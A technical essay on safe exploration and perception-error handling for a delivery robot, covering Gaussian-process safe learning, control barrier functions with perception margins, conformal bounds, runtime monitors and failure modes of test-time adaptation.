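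The result is good evidence that the method can work with two variables and a sensible starting point, but weaker evidence about how often it fails. If every trial had carried a 5% risk, 30 safe trials in a row would still happen about one time in five. The flights also don't test the theorem, because they used a fixed margin of two standard deviations, while the theorem's margin depends on the function's norm and has to hold at every step at once. An overhead camera system measured the drone's position and speed, so the safety scores never depended on the drone's own perception.

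### An image as the input

The most direct way to use the method on a delivery robot would be a safety model that predicts the clearance from the camera image. The kernel makes this impractical because it adds up the squared differences over every pixel, and a 640 by 480 image has 307,200 of them. If sensor noise makes two photographs of the same empty street differ at every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, the squared distance between them is 30.7. With a length-scale equal to the full brightness range, their correlation is about 0.0000002, so a test on one photograph gives the model practically no information about the other.

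A longer length-scale fixes that but creates a worse problem. A pedestrian in a dark coat who fills 1% of a dark image may change those pixels by only 5%. This adds 7.7 to the squared distance, a quarter of what the noise adds. Any kernel that treats the two noisy photographs as alike will therefore also treat images of the street with and without the pedestrian as nearly the same.

Deep networks handle images much better than Gaussian processes do, so engineers could use one to reduce each image to a few features for the Gaussian process. Schillinger notes that such networks do well on data like video when training data and computing power are plentiful, but can overfit when data are scarce, and safe learning begins with very little data about danger. If the network's features don't distinguish a dark coat from a dark wall, the safety model will give both the same clearance.

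### Wrong settings

The method can also fail with a single input. In the stopping example, the method classified 2.0 m/s as safe after the test at 1.5 m/s because the model assumed a correlation of 0.87. If the true correlation is 0.5, the test reduces the standard deviation at 2.0 m/s only to 0.43 m. The chance of hitting the dummy at that speed is then 8.3%, compared with the model's estimate of 0.8%.

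Engineers usually estimate the length-scale from the data, and the early data come from the safe region. At low speed on dry ground the clearance changes smoothly, which suggests a long length-scale, but these measurements don't show whether the wheels start to skid at 1.9 m/s. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend cautious settings, with short length-scales and large standard deviations, although the learner will then need more experiments. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer refit the settings after every measurement, which in their experience works better than keeping them fixed.

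SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant, which is one more setting that somebody can get wrong. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) removes that need by using only the Gaussian process to choose the safe test that is most informative about the constraint. The method also works on continuous inputs instead of a grid, but the kernel still has to suit the system.

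### Safe regions that don't touch

Suppose the robot's frame shakes between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s, which blurs the camera image and makes the robot brake late. At 2.0 m/s, the robot runs smoothly again. A safe set that grows outward from 1.5 m/s stops at 1.6 m/s, so it never reaches 2.0 m/s.

A short calculation shows how narrow a gap must be for the learner to cross it. Let the prior mean be zero, exactly at the limit, and the prior standard deviation be 1. After one exact measurement of a safety value *z*, an input with correlation *r* has a mean of *rz* and a standard deviation of *√(1 − r²)*. Its lower bound is at least zero when

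*r ≥ 2 / √(4 + z²)*

For *z* = 2, a comfortable margin, *r* must be at least 0.71, which limits the distance to 0.83 length-scales with the kernel above. The measured values are close to zero at the edge of an unsafe gap, so the maximum distance there is even shorter.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) aims to explore beyond the initial region without any failures. The learner tries a distant setting while monitoring the system's state, and switches back to a known safe controller while that controller can still recover. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that permits a fixed number of failures outside the region. For the delivery robot, the safe controller is an emergency stop, so a trial at 2.0 m/s would need enough room for the robot to stop however late it noticed the dummy. The engineers can provide that room in the yard, but nobody can guarantee it on a busy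 pavement. A successful trial in the yard would give the model a second starting point.

### Constraints that change

A clearance measured on dry ground in September may be wrong on wet leaves in November. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer handle gradual change by making time an input, so measurements lose influence as they age. In the stopping example, the rule would allow 2.0 m/s based on the test at 1.5 m/s only while the correlation between the day of the test and the present stayed above 0.92. Once the correlation fell below that, the standard deviation at 2.0 m/s would exceed 0.3 m, and the rule would bar that speed until somebody repeated the test.

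In a simulation of a system with regular seasons, over 99.5% of points were safe. In another simulation, where the safe area shrank by about half while the function's range grew more than 150-fold, between 3.5% and 3.8% of points were unsafe. Both systems changed according to smooth formulas. A sudden shower or a knocked camera bracket changes the clearance at once, and a model that assumes gradual drift will keep relying on tests made before the change.

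### Speed, distance and light

A natural way to avoid the problem with images is to leave them out of the safety model. Engineers could train it to predict the clearance from speed, brightness, and the distance to the pedestrian when braking begins, and leave the images to the perception module's acquisition function. The two-model design permits this because *f* and *g* can have different inputs and even be different kinds of model. The robot can't choose the brightness, but it can measure it and use the safety model to find which speeds are allowed at that level.

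The method can easily handle three inputs. If each spans about five length-scales, the model has roughly 125 distinct regions to learn, which a few weeks of tests with a dummy could cover. Adding slope, surface wetness and the pedestrian's walking speed raises the number to 15,625, so the engineers can't include every input that might matter.

Any factor the engineers leave out of the model's inputs adds scatter to the measurements, and a Gaussian process treats that scatter as normally distributed. Suppose that at one combination of speed, distance and light, the robot stops 0.8 m short of 95% of people. It fails to detect the other 5%, who wear dark coats, and hits them. The engineers record each collision as a clearance of −0.5 m. The mean clearance is then 0.74 m and the standard deviation is 0.28 m, so the mean minus two standard deviations is 0.17 m. The rule allows the combination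 even though the robot hits one person in twenty. If the engineers run only 20 tests on people dressed at random, there is a 36% chance that nobody wears a dark coat and the data contain no sign of the problem.

The engineers can partly fix this by testing with the hardest case they know, a dummy in a dark coat against a dark wall, and applying the resulting limits to everyone. The robot then drives more slowly than it needs to past most people, which is acceptable. However, this doesn't protect against hazards that nobody has identified, such as a child behind an open umbrella whom the module doesn't recognise as a person.

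With these precautions, the method is suitable for finding speed limits in a closed yard, where a dummy replaces the pedestrian and a tape measure gives the true clearance. Applying the limits on the street is harder, because one of the safety model's three inputs is the distance to the pedestrian. Berkenkamp's drone got its position from an overhead camera system, but the delivery robot gets the distance from its perception module. If the module places a person at 4 m when they are at 2 m, the safety model will allow a speed that is safe at 4 m but not at 2 m.

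## When the safety check depends on the module being improved

New data could correct errors in the module's distance estimates, but to collect the data the robot has to drive near people at dusk and rely on those same estimates. The difficulty takes the form of an argument:

1. The robot must judge the risk of an action before taking it.
2. It makes that judgement with its perception module.
3. The module is least reliable where new data would improve it most.
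4. So the robot's judgement is least reliable for the actions from which it would learn most.

### Exceptions to the argument

Premise 1 holds for any action that could hurt someone before the robot can undo it. It doesn't apply to passive collection on a route the robot would have taken anyway. It also doesn't apply to a parked robot that records passers-by, because an engineer can judge the parking place beforehand.

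Premise 2 describes a design choice. A delivery robot could also carry ultrasonic sensors, which time the echo of a sound pulse, and brake whenever they detect something close. A second sensor helps only if it fails on different people. If the camera misses 5% of pedestrians, the ultrasonic sensors miss 1%, and the misses are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 2,000. But thick clothing absorbs sound, and if the ultrasonic sensors miss a fifth of the people the camera misses, both miss one pedestrian in 100.

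Premise 3 is nearly true by construction, since an acquisition function selects images the module has not learned to interpret. Some of these images show things the robot can't hit, such as washing on a balcony or a statue on the far side of a canal. But the robot needs a source other than the module to know the object is harmless, such as a map that shows the canal. If its only evidence is the module's estimate that the statue is 60 m away, that estimate may be wrong, and premise 2 applies again.

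The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the informative actions are unsafe. A robot can act safely on a poor estimate if it can account for how poor the estimate is, as a driver does by slowing down in fog. This requires a perception error bound, which is an upper limit on the distance between the module's estimate and the truth. The argument is therefore strongest for a single-camera robot that moves among people without a reliable bound on its perception errors.

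### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have a standard way to turn a safe set into limits on a robot's commands. A control barrier function *h(x)* is non-negative when the state *x* is safe and negative when it isn't. A filter between the planner and the motors allows a command *u* only if

*ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)*

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command and *α* is a positive constant. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero.) Far from danger, *h* may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. If the planner's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it. Engineers fix this safe set in advance, whereas SafeOpt's grows as the learner tests it.

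Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from a standing pedestrian at distance *d*. Then *h = d − 0.5*, and driving straight towards the pedestrian at speed *v* makes *h* fall at the rate *v*. The condition becomes

*v ≤ α (d − 0.5)*

If *α* is 0.5 per second and the planner commands 1.4 m/s, the limit at 4 m is 1.75 m/s, so the filter changes nothing. The filter reduces the speed to 1.0 m/s at 2.5 m and to 0.25 m/s at 1 m. The robot never has to brake harder than 0.7 m/s², which the brakes from the dusk example can manage if we ignore their half-second delay.

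All this assumes that the filter receives the true distance. If the module overestimates distances by half, the robot stops at an estimated 0.5 m from the pedestrian, when the true distance is only 0.33 m.

### A margin for perception error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition. If *x̂* is the estimated state and *ε* is the perception error bound, the filter now requires

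*ḣ(x̂, u) − ε (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ |u|) ≥ −α h(x̂)*

The constants limit how fast each part of the original condition can change with the state. *L₁* covers the system's own motion, *L₂* covers *αh*, and *L₃* covers the effect of the command. Because the true state is at most *ε* from the estimate, the original condition's value at the true state can differ from its value at the estimate by no more than the amount subtracted. A command that still meets the condition after the subtraction is therefore safe at any state within *ε* of the estimate, including the true one.

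For the delivery robot, *L₁* and *L₃* are zero and *L₂* equals *α*, which gives *v ≤ α (d̂ − ε − 0.5)*. This is the limit the robot would have without the margin if every pedestrian were estimated to be *ε* closer. If the module estimates 2.5 m for someone who is 1.67 m away, *ε* has to be at least 0.83 m, and the speed limit drops from 1.0 to 0.58 m/s. The *L₃* term matters for systems in which an error changes what a command does. For example, when a robot's heading estimate is uncertain, the risk grows with its speed.

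If no command satisfies the condition, the filter can't return one. Dean and colleagues therefore describe a practical version that allows violations of the constraint but penalizes them heavily. They note that it doesn't necessarily keep the system safe.

### How many samples the bound requires

The margin is useful only if *ε* is small enough to let the robot move. Suppose a pedestrian is really at distance *d*. The lowest estimate that the bound permits is *d − ε*, and the filter then subtracts *ε* again. The robot can still advance only if *d − 2ε* is more than 0.5 m, which means

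*ε < T/2*, with *T = d − 0.5*

So *T* is twice the tolerable error. Dean and colleagues derive a general formula for *T* with the same factor of two. Their *T* is the larger of two quantities. One reduces to *d − 0.5* here, and the other measures whether a strong enough command could restore safety despite the error. A robot that can back away always has such a command, so the value used here is stricter than theirs, and it also lets the robot make progress.

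The next step is to connect *ε* to the training data. Dean and colleagues assume an error bound of the form

*ε ≤ Lγ + s/√n*

where *n* is the number of training samples whose true state lies within a distance *γ* of the present one. The first term is the error from relying on samples taken at slightly different states, and the second comes from noise in the labels, which averages out as *n* grows. Requiring the right-hand side to be less than *T/2* and rearranging gives the data condition:

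*n > 4s² / (T − 2Lγ)²*

With *s* = 0.5 m and *Lγ* = 0.05 m, the delivery robot needs the following:

| True distance to the pedestrian | *T* | Nearby samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2 |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 12 |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | more than 100 |
| 0.65 m | 0.15 m | more than 400 |
| 0.6 m or less | 0.1 m or less | no number is enough |

The problem is circular because the robot needs by far the most data at the distances its own safety margin rules out. Parking the robot is a practical solution, because people will walk past at 0.65 m and the robot can photograph them and label the images with a second sensor.

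For the last row, more images of the same kind don't help, because *Lγ* alone uses up the whole tolerable error. The operator has to count only samples from a smaller neighbourhood. Halving *γ* lowers the requirement to just over 400 samples at 0.6 m and just over 100 at 0.65 m. But a smaller neighbourhood also contains fewer samples. If two quantities describe the state, halving *γ* cuts the neighbourhood's area to a quarter, so at 0.65 m the robot needs about the same density of data as before. With six quantities, the volume falls to 1/64 and the required density is 16 times as high.

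The condition also depends on Dean and colleagues' assumption that the camera image is a fixed function of the state, from which the state can in principle be recovered exactly. This assumption does not hold on a street. A person at 0.9 m gives a different image in a white coat than in a dark one, so the state would have to include clothing and light. Twelve samples at 0.9 m are then enough for only one kind of clothing at one light level. Five kinds of clothing and four light levels would require 240 samples at 0.9 m and over 8,000 at 0.65 m.

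The form of the error bound is also an assumption. Dean and colleagues justify it for a simple method that averages the labels of similar images. Even for that method, their guarantee holds only with high probability at a single fixed image, and they note that extending it to a whole region is not trivial. They give no such proof for deep networks, which delivery robots would use.

*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method. It fits a Gaussian process that takes the module's estimate and returns a region likely to contain the true state, then searches for a controller and a barrier function that work for every state in that region. If the search fails because the region is too large, the algorithm takes new samples of the module's behaviour and tries again. If it never succeeds, it lists the estimates that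 caused the failure, so engineers can see where to improve the module. In simulation, choosing the samples adaptively reduced the number needed. However, the method assumes that someone can place the system in any chosen state and record the module's output there, which is easy in a simulator or a yard but not on a pavement at dusk.

### A Segway in simulation

Dean and colleagues tested the margin on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motors keep it balanced. A regression model estimated its position and pitch angle from each image taken by a fixed virtual camera. They trained the model on 800 images from a grid of positions and angles, with noisy labels from a simulated motion sensor. They envision using a cheap sensor in this way to calibrate a more complex one.

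They set *ε* to 0.2 and ran both filters from the same starting point. With the ordinary filter, the Segway left the safe set, although the largest error in the run was only 0.183. With the robust filter, it stayed inside. The largest error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover that run. The comparison shows that the margin can matter even when errors are moderate, but it's a single pair of runs.

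The test also avoids the problem of collecting the data, because engineers can photograph a simulated Segway at any lean angle. They would have to tilt a real one by hand or in a frame, which is another way of separating learning from operation.

### Letting the margin follow the uncertainty

A fixed bound measured in daylight is too small at dusk, while one large enough for dusk would slow the robot all day. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, make the margin proportional to an uncertainty score *U(y)* for each sensor reading *y*:

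*ε(y) = c · U(y)*

To find *c*, they take data similar to the training set, divide the module's actual error on each reading by its score, and use the largest ratio. They calculate one ratio for distance and one for direction, then combine them. At run time the filter needs no labels or information about how conditions have changed.

They tried two scores. One is the disagreement among five networks. The other, called SCOD, needs only one network and measures how poorly the training data support its output, much like the score that Banerjee and colleagues used on satellite images. In the first simulation, a model racing car used lidar to get past a single obstacle. The network had trained on small circular obstacles and now met squares, triangles and stars that were much larger. Each filter had 1,000 runs:

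| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from five networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In the second simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera in fog-like conditions while its controller steered it towards the obstacle. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with either margin.

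These are large improvements, but they don't show that the margin is a true bound. In the car runs with SCOD, the interval around the estimated distance contained the true distance in only 20.58% of time steps. The car still avoided collisions, so many of the errors outside the interval must have been harmless in that task. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to obstacles like those in the test. Yun and Azizan compared the adaptive margin with no margin at all, so it's unclear how much the adaptation contributes, and a fixed margin of similar size might have done as well.

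The calibration is more worrying because, before finding the largest ratio, Yun and Azizan discard readings whose uncertainty score is unusually far from the average. A reading with very low uncertainty and a real error would otherwise make *c* huge. When they widened the filter enough to let such readings back in, the ratio for distance rose from 0.037 to 0.086 and the car reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs. The pedestrian in the dark coat also combines a low score with a real error, so the calibration that makes the method practical leaves out the failures that the delivery robot most needs to survive.

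### Bounds that hold for a stated share of places

Conformal prediction limits how often the error exceeds a bound, instead of searching for the worst case. Suppose an operator measures the module's largest distance error on each of 99 streets and sorts the results. If the next street comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so with probability 95% it is no larger than the 95th smallest. This requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. But the smaller the permitted risk, the more streets the operator needs. A risk of 1 in 100 takes at least 99 streets, and 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999.

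Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, adapt this to a robot that navigates among furniture. Their detector draws boxes around chairs, and they enlarge each box to cover the whole chair. If they chose the enlargement using views along the robot's usual paths, the larger boxes would change those paths, and the robot would see the chairs from positions that the calibration didn't cover. They call this closed-loop distribution shift. They avoid it by giving each room a single score, the enlargement needed to cover its objects from every position in a large fixed sample. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on which path the planner chooses.

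The drawback of calibrating on the worst view in each room is a much larger box. For a target of 85%, this method enlarged the box by 0.73 m on each side, compared with 0.02 m for calibration on average views. In 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs, a four-legged robot using the larger boxes was safe in 90% of trials. With the smaller boxes, it collided in half of the trials, and the detector missed part of an obstacle in every trial.

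On a pavement, an extra 0.73 m around each of two people standing 2 m apart leaves a gap of 0.54 m, just the width of the robot described earlier. Dixit and colleagues recover some of the lost space by combining views. Since every enlarged box should contain the whole chair, the robot treats only the overlap of the boxes as occupied, and this overlap shrinks as the robot moves. The method works because chairs stay still. If a pedestrian walks far enough between two views, the boxes no longer overlap and the robot marks all the space as free. Dixit and colleagues list the restriction to static obstacles as a limitation of their work.

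The guarantee holds for any path within a room, but only if the rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, and active learning can violate that condition. Suppose that five of the operator's 99 streets are unlit and have the five largest errors. The 95th smallest error then belongs to one of the unlit streets, and the bound fails on the other four. The failure rate over all streets is still about 5%, as guaranteed, but if a robot seeks out unlit streets because they are informative, its error would exceed the bound on about four in five of them. The operator would have to calibrate on unlit streets separately and repeat this after each update, because the updated module makes different errors.

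### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

Building a margin into a barrier function usually requires replacing part of the controller. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, keep the controller unchanged and modify its input. They train a second network to take the module's output and return a set of true states that could have produced it. The system then passes the most dangerous state in the set to the controller as the true state. If the delivery robot's module reported 2.5 m and the set ran from 1.6 to 3.1 m, the controller would receive 1.6 m. The method preserves safety if the set always contains the true state and if a command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

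They tested the correction on a simulated car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with the real module. The correction made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe, and in those 33 the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

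Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the set didn't contain the true state. On separate test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller also seems to have mattered, since nine failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. A perception error bound therefore can't be assessed entirely apart from the system that uses it. The second network learned from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states in 20 kinds of weather. The simulator supplied the true states, but a real operator would need a lidar or a similar sensor to obtain them, and would face the problem of gathering data a second time.

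### Looking without moving closer

The margins so far only restrict the robot's movement. Khass, Cosse and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields*, also want the robot to gather information. They describe what they call a safety–perception deadlock, in which the sensors should point towards uncertain areas, but the safety margin grows around those areas and keeps the robot away.

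Their robot represents its surroundings as many small, blurred blobs fitted to camera images, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It treats each blob as an obstacle with an uncertain position and measures the danger by the average distance to it over the worst cases, which is the conditional value at risk again. The barrier function is a smooth, slightly cautious version of the smallest of these distances. Its condition limits the approach speed to *√(2ah)*, the highest speed from which the robot can stop within the margin *h* at its maximum braking rate *a*. With a braking rate of 1 m/s² and a margin of half a metre, the limit is 1 m/s.

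Two further barrier functions turn the camera towards informative directions. The filter may relax these two, with a penalty, but never the one for safety. As the safety margin shrinks, avoiding a collision takes priority over gathering information. Because these two functions affect only where the camera points, the robot can often learn something by turning its camera instead of driving closer. The robot also prioritizes parts of the map near its planned route, and examines a wider area where the route is risky. Khass and colleagues report that in simulation the method was safer and gained more information than earlier methods that use the same kind of map.

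Setting a limit on risk in this way doesn't remove the circularity, because the risk is computed from the same map that the camera is still improving. A pedestrian missing from the map has no blobs and adds nothing to the computed risk. The information gathered also improves only a map of one place and leaves the perception module unchanged. To improve the module, an operator would have to replace the measure of information with an acquisition function for training images.

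### Runtime monitors

The robot has to detect when the margin cannot be trusted. A runtime monitor can check the input, for instance by measuring brightness and blur or by comparing the image's features with those of the training set. It can also check the output for sudden jumps in distance or disagreement between networks. Each check can miss failures that the other catches. The output may look plausible even though the camera is failing, and a pedestrian may vanish from the output between two frames that pass the input check.

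The uncertainty scores in Yun and Azizan's car test distinguished unfamiliar scans from familiar ones well. Given one random scan of each kind, SCOD gives the unfamiliar scan the higher score 95.6% of the time, and the five networks do so 99.7% of the time. Yet it was the five networks that left the car stuck in two runs out of three. Detecting unfamiliar data is different from estimating how large the error is, and much unfamiliar data causes no dangerous error.

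A monitor also needs a threshold. At ten frames a second, if 1% of ordinary frames raise an alarm, the robot stops every ten seconds on average. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one stop every 28 hours if frames were independent. But a wet patch or a glaring lamp affects many consecutive frames, so false stops would be far more common. The rule also delays a justified stop by 0.2 seconds, during which a robot at full speed covers another 0.28 m.

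A monitor that relies on the network's features can also miss the dark coat. A monitor with its own sensor has a better chance of catching errors that can't be detected from those features.

When an alarm flags an image as unfamiliar, a learning robot can both slow down and save the image for training. Once it has recorded the scene, caution no longer conflicts with learning. In their review of earlier work, Yun and Azizan describe several methods that instead use barrier functions or similar tools to keep a robot within familiar conditions. Such a robot never gathers the data it lacks, and the approach fails when unfamiliar conditions, such as nightfall, can't be avoided.

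### When stopping is unsafe

An alarm helps only if the robot has something safer to do. Yun and Azizan cite a 2017 navigation system by Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy that returned to a safe default behaviour when its measurements were unfamiliar. They also cite several later systems that switch to a fallback controller, but warn that these responses may come too late. If a pedestrian is already within the robot's stopping distance, an alarm can reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it.

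Stopping also works only if the robot is safe when stationary. The Segway falls over when its motors stop. A multirotor drone can hover only while it can estimate its position, and it needs clear ground to land. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Each of these needs another fallback, which may require the perception that has just failed.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how this can happen. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over was a sensible fallback for most collisions, but choosing it safely depended on a correct estimate of what had happened.

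One remedy is to prepare the fallback while the robot can still see well. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross 3 m of tram track. Before it leaves the kerb, it checks that the far side is clear and stores the path. If the monitor raises an alarm halfway across, the robot follows the stored path for the remaining 1.5 m, which takes about 1.1 seconds. A pedestrian can also walk 1.5 m in that time, so the clear area has to be at least 1.5 m wider than the robot needs. Ultrasonic sensors or a bumper should still stop the robot if someone steps in.

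A robot gathering data triggers more alarms than one on a familiar route, because it goes where its module is weak. An operator can allow for this by permitting detours only where the robot can safely stop at any point, such as on wide pavements and in quiet squares. The robot would keep any images it happened to record at tram tracks and level crossings, but would never go there to collect them.

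## Updating the model during operation, and how updates go wrong

Collecting dusk images doesn't change the perception module until a person or a program trains it on them. In offline retraining, engineers do this between releases and test the result before any robot uses it. In test-time adaptation, the deployed model updates itself on incoming images, usually without labels, so the robot might see better the same evening instead of the following month. But the robot relies on each new version immediately, and with one update for every 64 images, an hour of dusk produces 563 untested versions.

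### What changes, and on what signal

Some methods change every weight in the network. A more cautious choice is to change only the normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network within a steady range. Such a layer turns a feature value *v* into

*γ (v − m) / s + β*

where *m* and *s* are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and *γ* and *β* are learned weights. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, these make up about 53,000 of 25.6 million weights.

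Another option is to leave the network unchanged and train a small part attached to it. *TAPS* (Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Bhanja, 2025) does this with a model that compares images with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". *TAPS* turns part of the text into adjustable numbers, called a prompt, and updates them after every image. A module can also keep all its weights fixed and add labelled examples to a stored set, which it compares with each new image. Deleting an example then undoes its effect exactly.

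Changing less of the network limits the damage a bad update can do. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) trained networks on one true label at a time and compared the effects of changing different layers. Changing only the last layer, which turns features into an answer, gave the most stable results. Changing the later blocks of ResNet-50 sharply raised its error.

True labels are scarce during operation, so most methods train on the model's own predictions.

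### Making predictions more certain

Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, trains the model to be more certain. For a batch of *n* images with predicted probabilities *pᵢ*, it minimises the average entropy:

*L = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)*

It recomputes *m* and *s* from each batch and adjusts *γ* and *β* to reduce *L*. Huzaifa and colleagues explain that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its top prediction, so restoring the confidence should help.

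The method therefore depends on the preferred answer being right. Suppose the module has to decide whether a dark upright patch is a person or a shadow. If *p* is its probability for "person" and *z = ln(p / (1 − p))* is the log-odds, a training step of size *η* on the entropy (in natural logarithms) changes the log-odds to

*z + η z p (1 − p)*

A positive *z* grows and a negative *z* falls. With a step size of 1, ten steps move the prediction for one patch from 0.60 to 0.90 and for another from 0.40 to 0.10. If both patches show people, the second prediction was slightly wrong at first and is now confidently wrong. Its entropy has fallen from 0.97 to 0.47 bit, so the training appears to have worked. Any acquisition function based on entropy will also rank the image lower, so it is less likely to receive a corrective label.

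Tent's entropy loss needs class probabilities, which a network that outputs only a single distance does not produce. For the delivery robot, Tent therefore suits the detector better than the distance network.

Recomputing the statistics accounts for some of the improvement credited to Tent. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui, Li and Ji, 2024) reports tests of several methods on PACS, a set of pictures in four styles. A network trained on photographs recognised 28.0% of the cartoons with its original values of *m* and *s*, and 64.9% when it took them from the current batch. Tent, which also trains *γ* and *β*, scored 64.6%.

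### How a pedestrian becomes a shadow

Changing shared weights can make correct predictions wrong. For example, suppose a batch contains 64 dark patches, 60 of them shadows and four of them people. If the module gives each shadow a 0.2 probability of being a person and each person a 0.6 probability, it classifies all 64 correctly. Suppose the update then changes one number that is added to every patch's log-odds, much as *β* is added inside the network.

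The 60 shadows push that number down, and the four people push it up, but far more weakly. After two updates with a step size of 1, the predicted probability that each of the four is a person has dropped to just under 0.50. From then on, reducing the entropy of their predictions also pushes the number down, and after ten updates the probability is 0.20. The average entropy fell throughout, even though the module now classifies all four people as shadows with fairly high confidence, and those were the only classifications that mattered for safety.

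If this continues, the model gives every image the same answer. A model that always answers "shadow" with certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible loss. This seems to have happened to Tent when Gui and colleagues tested it on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged images with 200 classes. With ten updates per batch, its accuracy on most kinds of damage was exactly 0.50%, the score of a model that gives every image the same label. They had also trained it on 4,500 randomly chosen true labels, but this did not prevent the collapse. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues note that such failures often happen silently, and propose statistical alarms to detect them.

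### A teacher that changes slowly

CoTTA, published by Qin Wang and colleagues in 2022, tries to avoid these errors by keeping a second copy of the model. The copy, or teacher, labels each image, and the working model trains on these pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights *w̄* then move a little towards the working model's weights *w*:

*w̄ ← μ w̄ + (1 − μ) w*

With *μ* at 0.999, the teacher takes 693 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed *w*. A robot that updates on every frame makes these updates in 69 seconds. The teacher can therefore average out a few seconds of glare, but it will absorb an error that lasts all evening. The working model learns the error from the teacher's labels, and the teacher's weights then move toward those of the working model.

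CoTTA has had mixed results on still images. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) tested it on hand-drawn sketches with a transformer trained on photographs. The transformer misclassified 70.6% of the sketches without adaptation and 98.2% with CoTTA. With ResNet-50, however, CoTTA lowered the error rate from 75.9% to 69.9%.

### Forgetting, repeated frames and a dirty lens

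Forgetting happens because adapting to dusk changes the same weights the module uses by day, and the loss contains no daytime images to limit the change. When Gui and colleagues ran Tent through paintings, cartoons and sketches with ten updates per batch, its accuracy on the original photographs fell from 99.7% to 62.6%. The closest match to the delivery robot is still the driving simulation by Sun and colleagues, in which a model adapted to night and then did worse when day returned.

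Repeated video frames skew the batch statistics. Suppose one feature responds to dark upright shapes. On a mixed street it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so a person with a value of 4 stands out at two standard deviations above the mean. If the robot then stops behind a queue of people in dark coats and records the same queue ten times a second, the batch mean rises to 3.8 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.4. The layer corrects for the queue as if it were a change in the light, so the same person is now only half a standard deviation above the mean and looks like background.

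Results from Huzaifa and colleagues are consistent with this. They reduced the batch size from 64 to 16 images, which makes batch statistics less representative. On a set of artistic pictures, the error of a ResNet-50 that uses such statistics rose from 52.3% to 55.1%, while the error of a transformer, which normalises each image separately, fell from 43.4% to 41.5%. None of these streams was video, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be on a street.

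Bad images do lasting harm for a related reason. If a raindrop sits on the lens for 30 seconds, a frozen model makes poor estimates until the drop runs off. A model that adapts on every frame has by then made 300 updates to suit the blur, and it keeps them. Wang and Ding's results on ImageNet-C, which tests a model on 15 kinds of image damage in turn, give an idea of the harm. After Tent had adapted to ten kinds of noise, blur and weather, the network misclassified 56.0% of images whose only defect was excess brightness. The same network misclassified 41.1% of them without any adaptation, and 32.7% when Tent started afresh on them.

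An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In 2023, Tong Wu and colleagues showed that someone who controls a few images in a batch can change a model's predictions for the other images, because the model adapts to the batch as a whole.

### Resets, replay and limits on change

The simplest remedy is to return to the frozen model from time to time. On ImageNet-C, where the network's error was 82.0% without adaptation, resetting it whenever the type of image corruption changed lowered Tent's average error from 70.9% to 56.9% and CoTTA's from 69.8% to 61.5%. The benchmark signals each change, but a robot gets no such signal when it turns into a darker street. It could instead reload the frozen model before every round, or at sunrise and sunset. This would keep Tuesday evening's errors from carrying over to Wednesday morning, but errors could still build up for a long time within a round,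 and each reset would also discard whatever the module had learned correctly.

CoTTA includes a gentler version, which returns a small random share of the weights to their original values at each step.

Replay mixes older examples into each update. It made a large difference in the terrain study by Hindel and colleagues, where learning each new surface otherwise overwrote what the model had learned about earlier ones. Wang and Ding found a smaller effect. Storing 300 labelled images from the test stream reduced the average error on ImageNet-C from 53.8% to 52.7% with one new label per batch, and from 51.9% to 50.9% with three. It also matters which examples are kept. When their store is full, Sarkar and colleagues remove an example from the largest class, choosing the one the model already predicts best. On the robot, a rule like this would stop thousands of pictures of pavement from displacing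 the few of people at one metre.

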